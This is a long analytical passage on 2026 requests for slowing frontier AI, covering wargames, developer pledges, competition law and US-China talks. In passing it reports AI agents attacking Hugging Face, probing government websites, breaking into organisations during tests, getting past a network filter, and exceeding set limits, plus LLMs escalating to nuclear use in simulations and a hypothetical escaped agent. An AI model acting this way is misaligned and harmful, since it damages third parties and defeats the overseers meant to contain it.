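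No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Ignorance of the risks is unlikely to be the reason, since at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. The game's format may be a better explanation. A team that delays on the final turn has no later turn in which to deploy, so it has the same weak incentive to delay as a country in the RAND model when AGI is about to arrive.

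The 43 games also can't give a success rate. The evidence is mainly the recollections of three facilitators, who helped design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the games. Their account is more useful as a list of ways an agreement could fail. They also came to think that a good outcome often requires an agreement that lets democratic and non-democratic governments keep their autonomy. This is close to the assurance that *Demonstrating Restraint* models.

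Newer exercises mostly address questions other than whether requests to slow down succeed. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game about when a competitor might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's programme. RAND's *Infinite Potential* draws on 26 games, played between June 2025 and February 2026, in which players respond to emergencies caused by advanced AI. These exercises could help a government prepare for a refused request or a loss of control, but neither was designed to measure how often requests succeed.

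### Games between language models

Researchers can run thousands of games cheaply by having language models play the governments. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) simulated eight countries with each of five models. All five tended to escalate, often by building up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) had AI players control two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and argues that nobody yet knows where such escalation comes from.

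Simulation games played by language models are so far weak evidence about how governments would behave. A model doesn't face the loss of a country, and it may escalate because its training data contains many stories and histories of crises that got worse. Small changes in its instructions can also change its behaviour. Running a game a thousand times doesn't help much, because every run samples the same model rather than a different government. The results are more directly relevant if governments use such models as advisers in a real negotiation.

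### Stakes, students and scripts

Laboratory players usually have only a few dollars at stake, but larger sums do not necessarily end cooperation. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, studied a British game show that ended in a variant of the prisoner's dilemma worth more than $20,000 on average. Contestants, who talked to each other before choosing, cooperated 53% of the time. But no contestant risked a company or a country's security by cooperating.

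Students playing alone may also be easier to persuade than organizations. In *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003), Wildschut and colleagues combined many experiments and found that groups compete more than individuals do. A government is a group of groups, any of which may block restraint, as Tirpitz did in Germany.

In experiments where the party making the request follows a script, that party keeps its promises, and no election can change its policy. If the other player exploits it, it can recover in later rounds. An AI developer that pauses and loses its lead may not get a second chance, and its rival knows this when deciding how to respond.

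Players can also see the payoffs, so they know that mutual restraint is worth more than a mutual race. Governments have to guess the payoffs, and one that is ahead may expect to win. An experimenter could reproduce this by hiding the payoffs and giving one player reason to believe that racing would benefit them.

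## Requests between AI developers

Outside the laboratory, AI developers have already had to answer requests for restraint without knowing the payoffs. The main public requests since 2023 came from campaigners and employees as well as from developers:

| Date | Who asked whom | What the asker offered | How anyone could check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | An open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause for six months | Nothing | It asked for a verifiable pause but gave no method | No leading developer paused |
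| September 2025 | Hunger strikers asked Google DeepMind and Anthropic to stop | Nothing | No method | Neither company made a pledge |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis spoke in favour of a joint pause | His support, if everyone joined | No method | Amodei agreed in principle |
| July 2026 | Employees of several developers asked Washington for a framework | Nothing they could deliver alone | Left to the framework | Amodei took up their phrase |
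| 12 September 2026 | Amodei asked all frontier developers to pace themselves | Evaluators inside Anthropic at once | The evaluators | Altman matched the offer, and Musk agreed in three words |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei asked Congress and other developers for speed limits | A six-week delay and a 14-day waiting period | Mostly Anthropic's own account | Too recent to judge |
| 30 November 2026 | OpenAI asked other developers for shared standards | Figures on its own progress | OpenAI's own measurements | Too recent to judge |

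### Requests before 2026

In its 2018 charter, long before anyone asked for a pause, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This promise goes well beyond a slowdown, but OpenAI judges whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI to qualify. It has continued to compete with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

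The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It also called for governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not act quickly. In April, Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical nuance. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. OpenAI was therefore doing part of what the letter called for, but it had not changed its plans to do so.

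The letter asked developers to pause only the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, which favoured OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI was the only developer known to have a model that strong, so the others could have observed the pause and kept training until they caught up. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had registered a new AI company, xAI, that same month.

In September 2025 Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He wanted Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other major developers did too. Guido Reichstadter, on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, wanted Anthropic to stop whatever the others did. Hassabis's remark at Davos four months later came close to what Trazzi had asked for, though Hassabis spoke only of advocating a pause and did not commit DeepMind to one. There is no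 sign that the hunger strike influenced him.

### How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training, whatever its rivals did, if its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

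That exception applies when the race is closest. If two developers with this policy are level, neither has a lead, so both can continue without breaking their promise, even if each thinks its next model is dangerous.

By June 2026 Anthropic was offering to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by a software engineer, describes this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. It also recounts a case in which Anthropic held back without such a condition. Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had withheld its Mythos model from release between February and June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic's written commitments became weaker during 2026, but it sometimes acted more cautiously than they required.

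### Amodei's three steps and the first replies

"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' petition published in July, was addressed to Washington and could not commit any company to slow down. Amodei linked to it in September when he used the phrase to describe his own plan. He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI systems had begun to accelerate AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, if it was as poorly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He asked every developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

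The first of his three steps, embedded evaluators, is the most concrete. Each company would give an outside team ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they are trained. In the second step, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on progress. The third would extend coordination to authoritarian governments.

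Amodei considers the evaluators the key to verifying any later promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In Anthropic's version, the evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

Altman said within a day that OpenAI would match the commitment to evaluators, and promised details soon. Musk posted "Dario is right" but announced no change at xAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

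Altman gave a fuller answer on 14 September, reported in Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He said that pacing meant accepting slower progress than OpenAI could otherwise achieve, but not stopping. He also said that OpenAI now wrote a "safety case", an explicit argument that a step is safe, before any large run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that it expected to make a model much more capable. This adds a check before training to OpenAI's existing safety review before release. But OpenAI writes and judges the argument itself, so a rival learns little from knowing that one exists.

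### What the two companies claimed in November

On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published an essay on slowing down. The essays make different claims about the competitive disadvantage of doing so, although the claims appear much the same in press accounts.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". It does not quantify the cost or say how long the pause lasted. OpenAI also describes the position of a player in an assurance game, complaining that it increasingly has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

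Amodei makes the broader claim that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead. He also reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic is using the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

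Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial, because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks would be half its lead. But starting pretraining six weeks late would not necessarily delay the finished model by six weeks, since researchers can improve their data and methods while they wait.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic's own.

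Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that once AI systems are building their successors, six more generations might follow before models reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days would total roughly 12 to 18 months, near the bottom of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Both totals probably overstate the delay, because a company could keep doing research with the previous model during each wait.

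OpenAI proposed a measure instead of a waiting period. It wants developers to pass successive capability thresholds only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient, and suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the *n* words that actually come next the probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub>, its perplexity is

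(p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>)<sup>−1/n</sup>.

OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has fallen over time, and Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that it called on others to do the same. A model that gives every correct word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower.

Perplexity is useful for comparing developers only if they all test on the same unseen text and adjust for differences in how their models divide text into units. It also misses much of what reinforcement learning adds, since a model can become better at hacking without becoming better at predicting the next word. OpenAI accepts that other tests would have to accompany it. Publishing the figures could also backfire, because in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a developer tries harder when it learns that a rival is close.

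### Did the request cause the slowdown?

OpenAI did slow down in 2026, but the order of events suggests that its own accidents mattered more than Amodei's request:

- **11–13 July:** OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face.
- **18 August:** OpenAI announces that it has paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and that its largest planned run remains on hold.
- **28 August:** It restarts the large run.
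- **11 September:** Bloomberg reports that Altman has told employees the company is open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, as Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relays.
- **12 September:** Amodei publishes his essay.
- **20 September:** By OpenAI's account, an agent in a training run gets past a network filter and contacts an outside chatbot.
- **About 25 September:** OpenAI announces a wider pause in training and evaluating its most capable models.

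The August pause came before the essay, so the essay can't have caused it. The September pause came after the essay, but also within days of another incident. The Associated Press linked the September pause to a different incident, in which agents had probed American government websites during the summer. Amodei's support for pacing might still have made that pause longer, or easier for Altman to defend to his investors, but no public evidence settles whether it did.

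Anthropic has also paused work after incidents of its own. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. No incident prompted the delay to pretraining, but Anthropic was making a request, not responding to one. The delay shows that a developer asking a rival to slow down will accept some sacrifice itself, but it does not yet show whether a rival will follow.

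Google is a rough comparison for OpenAI because it received the same public request but had no publicly known incident on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by the partisan site Freedom Bunker, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. If the request alone had been enough, Google should have slowed down too. However, this compares only two companies, and Google may have slowed its training without anyone outside knowing.

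The best evidence that the request had an effect is Altman's promise of embedded evaluators. Within a day, he praised the idea and said OpenAI would do the same, so the request almost certainly determined the timing and form of the promise. It's less clear that it changed what OpenAI would eventually have done. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack and published a report on 26 August. Anthropic had also let outsiders in before September. According to Wiblin (2026), by May a tester had spent three weeks inside the company imagining how a malicious version of its model Claude might behave. The White House's voluntary accord of 29 September recommended similar steps, so it is harder to credit Amodei with anything companies did afterwards.

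Amodei argues that one developer's restraint can spread to others, a process he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. CA23 (2026), a critic, grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. The mechanism suits practices that are easy to copy, such as publishing a risk report. A competitor that slowed its training might attract staff, but it would also fall behind, and Amodei gives no example of a rival that slowed down because of recruitment.

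### What outsiders can confirm

| Response | Example | What outsiders can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Altman and Musk endorse pacing | The full statement |
| Evaluator access | METR researchers work inside Anthropic | Who is there and what they publish |
| Delayed release | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The release dates, but seldom the original plan |
| Slower training | Anthropic delays pretraining until January | Very little without access to the company |

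Anthropic has given evaluators the most access. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access there since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026). Others can confirm this change, but it is not a slowdown.

The effect of a delayed release is harder to assess. In late September, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. By late November OpenAI had released the newer Astra 6.2, so customers waited perhaps a month or two for a stronger model. This is the best-documented delay to a release, and it may have done little to slow the company.

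Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Developers finish most of a model's training well before they release it, so the models of autumn 2026 largely reflect decisions made before the essay. Critics nonetheless treat these releases as proof that the talk of slowing down was empty. If training did slow that autumn, the gap should appear in the releases of 2027. The continued releases do show that neither company had stopped competing for customers.

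Slower training is the most important response and the hardest for outsiders to confirm. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security work is good enough for training to begin. The author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. That risk makes the prospectus better evidence than the essay. The waiting period is harder to check than the delay, because Anthropic has to decide which research counts as safety work and which makes models more capable, and many projects do both.

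Embedded evaluators could narrow this gap by looking at training schedules, asking staff about them and publishing what they find. Whether a rival believes their findings would depend on whether it trusts the evaluators and whether they can see every large cluster of chips. Work on compute verification tries to solve the second problem.

### Competition law

American law forbids competitors to agree to limit their output or hold back products, and a good motive is not a complete defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the claim that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers that agreed to train more slowly would make a similar argument in their defence.

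Even asking a rival to slow down can be legally risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, because its chief executive had used a call with stock analysts to invite its main rival to end a price war. A public essay about safety is very different from an offer to fix prices, but a company's lawyers would still want its chief executive to avoid proposing specific terms.

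Amodei therefore wants a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety without governments having to take part. Constantin points out that Europe has no such waiver to grant. The European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so companies must judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal. The closest guidance it has written since then on joint standards between competitors covers sustainability.

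Altman answered that companies need not wait for an exemption from competition law, and for many measures he is right. A developer can admit evaluators, write safety cases or delay its own training without any agreement with a competitor, even after seeing a competitor do the same. Competition law mainly obstructs the second step of Amodei's plan, in which companies jointly limit their rate of progress. A statute that set the limit would remove most of the problem, because each company would be obeying the law instead of an agreement with its rivals. This may be one reason Amodei addressed so much of his November essay to legislators.

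### Investors

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It had warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. That warning makes restraint easier to defend, because shareholders knew about the risk when they bought.

Shares in AI companies fell on 14 September as investors weighed the calls to slow down, according to Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν*. But Anthropic's shares rose on 30 November, when it announced its delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters figure of about 8% in early trading, while Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) gives 5%. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the essay. At most, it suggests that they did not regard a six-week delay as a serious loss. An investor might tolerate a short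 delay at one company and still object to a slowdown long enough to be useful for safety.

### Developers that do not join

A company that slows down alone falls behind once the delay exceeds its lead. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead to give up when it most needs to pause. If so, a longer pause would only let a less careful competitor take the lead, unless that competitor also slowed down.

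Chinese developers have not joined, and senior Chinese AI figures rejected the November essays within days, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. The usual reply is that American developers could still slow down together without giving up too much. Alongside its estimates of the gap, ChinaTalk makes the commercial argument that American companies would lose some revenue, but not necessarily to Chinese ones. It also notes that each step up in capability multiplies the compute required, so a developer that gave up a large share of its compute would lose less ground than one might expect.

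That argument supports a slowdown of months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. The two agree that a slowdown would help, but Lifland thinks a purely domestic one would provide too little time, even if American companies kept to it fully.

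### Are the leaders protecting themselves?

Critics most often object that these requests come from companies with a market position to protect. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that companies able to afford large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out, Freedom Bunker reports. David Sacks, who has advised Donald Trump on AI, called the idea of a regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American driver-licensing offices known for long queues, and predicted that models would wait for approval while China carried on. China's state-owned *China Daily* compared the proposed coordination to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*.

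Fortune (2026) argues, in reply to Sacks, that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. This addresses the claim that rules would ruin the American industry, but not the suspicion that they would favour whoever is ahead.

How much a proposed slowdown would favour the leading developer depends on the rule. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier would bind the leader and leave a follower free to catch up, so a company protecting its lead should not want one. A leader's request for compulsory audits gives more reason to suspect self-interest, because audits cost about the same whatever a company's size and so burden smaller developers most. A request for a joint limit on the rate of progress gives the most reason for suspicion, since the limit would preserve the ranking that existed when it began.

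A developer can also be both self-interested and sincere. Anthropic may gain a reputation for safety, recruits and friendly regulation from a delay that also makes its next model safer. A rival deciding whether to follow cares less about Anthropic's motives than about whether the delay is real and how much Anthropic lost by it. The METR researchers could help show whether the delay is real by publishing the start date of the next pretraining run and Anthropic's schedule from before it decided to wait.

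## Requests between the United States and China

There is no public record of either government formally asking the other to slow frontier training. Neither the White House nor Beijing mentioned such a request in their accounts of the leaders' three meetings in 2026, though either could have made one privately. American companies appealed to everyone to slow down, but officials in both capitals rejected the appeals, and the two governments agreed on smaller matters. These responses are some evidence of how a formal request would fare, because the same officials would have to answer it.

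### A promise about nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, according to Fudan University. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They did not meet again on AI while Biden was president.

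On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They proposed no way to verify this, and inspections would probably have been of little use, since either side could change its software the day after an inspection.

The United States and China could agree to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons because the promise required them to give up almost nothing. Few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war, and the Biden administration had already made human control its official policy in 2022. A government is also better off keeping a human in charge even if its rival does not, so neither had to trust the other. The main exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike and might want to automate its retaliation. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for this in the 1980s. By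 contrast, a government may be most tempted to continue frontier AI training when its rival has stopped.

The promise covers the decision to launch but not the software used to warn a president of an attack. A president who believed a false warning from that software could order a launch without either government breaking the promise.

### Summits in Beijing and Washington

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and China's foreign ministry confirmed that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most capable models away from non-state actors (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). Such a protocol would protect both governments from terrorists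 and criminals without slowing either country's developers.

In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the two countries would hold the talks before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. Amodei published his essay twelve days before the visit. On 14 September the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-owned *China Daily* called Amodei, Altman and Musk's support for a slowdown a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. According to The Straits Times, *China Daily* argued that the United States was now trying to hold back Chinese software because restrictions on chips had failed.

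That same day a Chinese standards body released an updated AI safety framework, drafted under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework warned that AI was tending towards recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction might escape human control. Amodei had given much the same reason for slowing down. The framework was probably almost finished before his essay appeared, so it is better evidence of what Chinese officials already thought than of any influence he had on them.

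American politicians were also reluctant to slow down. On 15 September the Speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China. Bessent said that laboratories should be accountable for what they build but that it was important to stay ahead. The Chinese state tabloid Global Times reported both statements in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

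*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials had announced plans for an AI incident line before Trump and Xi met. The summit's published results were this channel and a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the word "artificial". They included no limit on development. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, in which the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council promised it "in November 2026". The word "next" suggests that both governments regarded their talks just before the summit as the first.

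Trump ruled out a slowdown the next day, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead over China at a year or more, perhaps two, which is well above the usual estimate of about seven months, and he took it as a reason to keep going. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His reluctance to open up matches Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why states refuse inspectors, and it would apply to a verified agreement as much as to joint research.

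### What an incident channel could do

Neither government explained which incidents would count or what it would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). An obvious candidate is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

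Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital in Chengdu. Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. If the two governments had a channel for such emergencies, Washington could call within hours, explain what had happened and help to stop the agent. This would reduce the risk of a war that neither country wanted, but it would not prevent the developer from resuming training the next morning.

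The channel might still make a later request to slow down more persuasive, because a government would find it harder to dismiss accident reports it could investigate itself than a rival's warnings. But governments may withhold the most useful reports, because describing how an AI agent escaped can also reveal its capabilities.

Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He argued that the United States is ahead, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

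### Shenzhen and the missing exchange

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. At the wider summit of Pacific economies there, he called AI "almost completely good" but said that "we have to be careful".

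The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this does not appear in any written statement. The Chinese account also does not mention limits on military systems.

If Bessent is right, the two governments have extended the 2024 promise from nuclear weapons to major military operations. This is harder to keep, because a drone that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. But nobody has said how much human involvement is enough. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. If approving the whole operation is enough, the promise would allow almost anything the armed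 forces already want to do. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

The promised AI exchange may not have happened. Kanchwala, citing a South China Morning Post report, writes that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, and describes the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. The two presidents did discuss AI for part of an hour, so either government could claim to have met the deadline, but most people would not call that a dialogue on technical risks.

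The two governments held talks on other subjects that month. Trade officials held the first meeting of a new board by video on 13 November, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Military officers discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and safety at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The governments announced these meetings but no AI session, which suggests that there was none. However, China's defence ministry waited ten days after the Washington talks ended to describe them, so an AI session in the last days of November could still have been unannounced in early December.

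| Date | Meeting | What came out of it on AI | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | An exchange of complaints and views | No second round under Biden |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Human control over nuclear use | No published rules or checks |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | A promise to hold a dialogue | Talks before the September summit |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | No confirmed session by early December |
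| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | By Bessent's account, human involvement in military decisions | No written text |

The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News Xi would attend. Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) reports a vaguer remark, that China would be represented in some form. The summit's main themes are deregulation, energy security and new technologies, so AI could come up, but there is no public sign that either government plans to propose a slowdown.

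### Chinese opinion

Many Chinese commentators think American calls for a slowdown are insincere. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Global Times in September. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, of a research academy under the commerce ministry, said Americans assume that other countries would do to them what they would do to others. State media chose these experts and had a position to support, so their comments are a poor guide to what Chinese researchers think in private, but they show how Beijing would probably present an American request to its own public.

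Others object to a general slowdown whatever its motives. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, two days after Anthropic and OpenAI published their latest essays, Gao Wen said that "development is paramount". Gao directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. According to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), he argued that regulators should make systems trustworthy rather than restrict development over one worry or another. Gong Ke, who heads a state-backed institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist.

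The aviation comparison supports a fast pace less than Gong suggests. Regulators can ground an aircraft type until its maker fixes a fault, and a new design may wait years for approval. A comparable rule for AI would delay some models considerably, but the delay would depend on evidence about a particular system instead of a speed limit set in advance, as in Amodei's proposal.

Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. This is close to the American worry about recursive self-improvement, which took up much of the discussion in Hong Kong. Beijing might therefore be more receptive to a request to keep AI systems from redesigning themselves without supervision than to a request to train more slowly. But Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross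 the limits set for it. If he is right, a rule like Gao's would take effect only after the dangerous step.

Several Chinese writers and officials openly favour working with the United States on safety. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks, and argues for practical cooperation alongside competition (Xiao (2026), *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Another scholar, Xiao Junyong, warned in May that AI was moving into nuclear decision-making and that the window for cooperation was narrowing (Xiao (2026), *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*). Premier Li Qiang told an economic conference that the world risked "losing control" of technologies such as AI if governments regulated them too slowly (The Standard, *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing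 control*).

Even the *China Daily* editorial that attacked the slowdown said the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone. It objected partly because Amodei had addressed his request mainly to companies in democracies, and it said that a global framework without China was "not quite global". A government-to-government proposal would meet that objection, but not the suspicion that it was meant to preserve the American lead.

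In Hong Kong, Gong also wanted the two governments to start using the incident channel by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. They had probably not yet done so, since he was still asking for it. People in both countries who are worried about AI but would not accept a slowdown can still do this kind of work, and Fudan University (2026) describes the May summit as having moved AI into a more pragmatic framework of this sort.

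### Asking for restraint while withholding chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The latest restriction, which came into force on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they cannot buy at home. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also cover chips already installed, if a data centre starts using them for this purpose.

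The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts as roughly 15,800 units. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800), close to the figure of 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

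Seven hundred and fifty H100s are enough for a good deal of AI work but not for frontier training. At 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, they could train a model like DeepSeek-V3.1 in about five months, but a model like GPT-5 would take seven years.

The Commerce Department issued the rule, but its export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets this unusual wording as a sign that the administration was divided over issuing the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent had also negotiated the AI incident channel with Beijing, so Chinese officials were discussing shared dangers with the head of a department that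 was writing new restrictions on them. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

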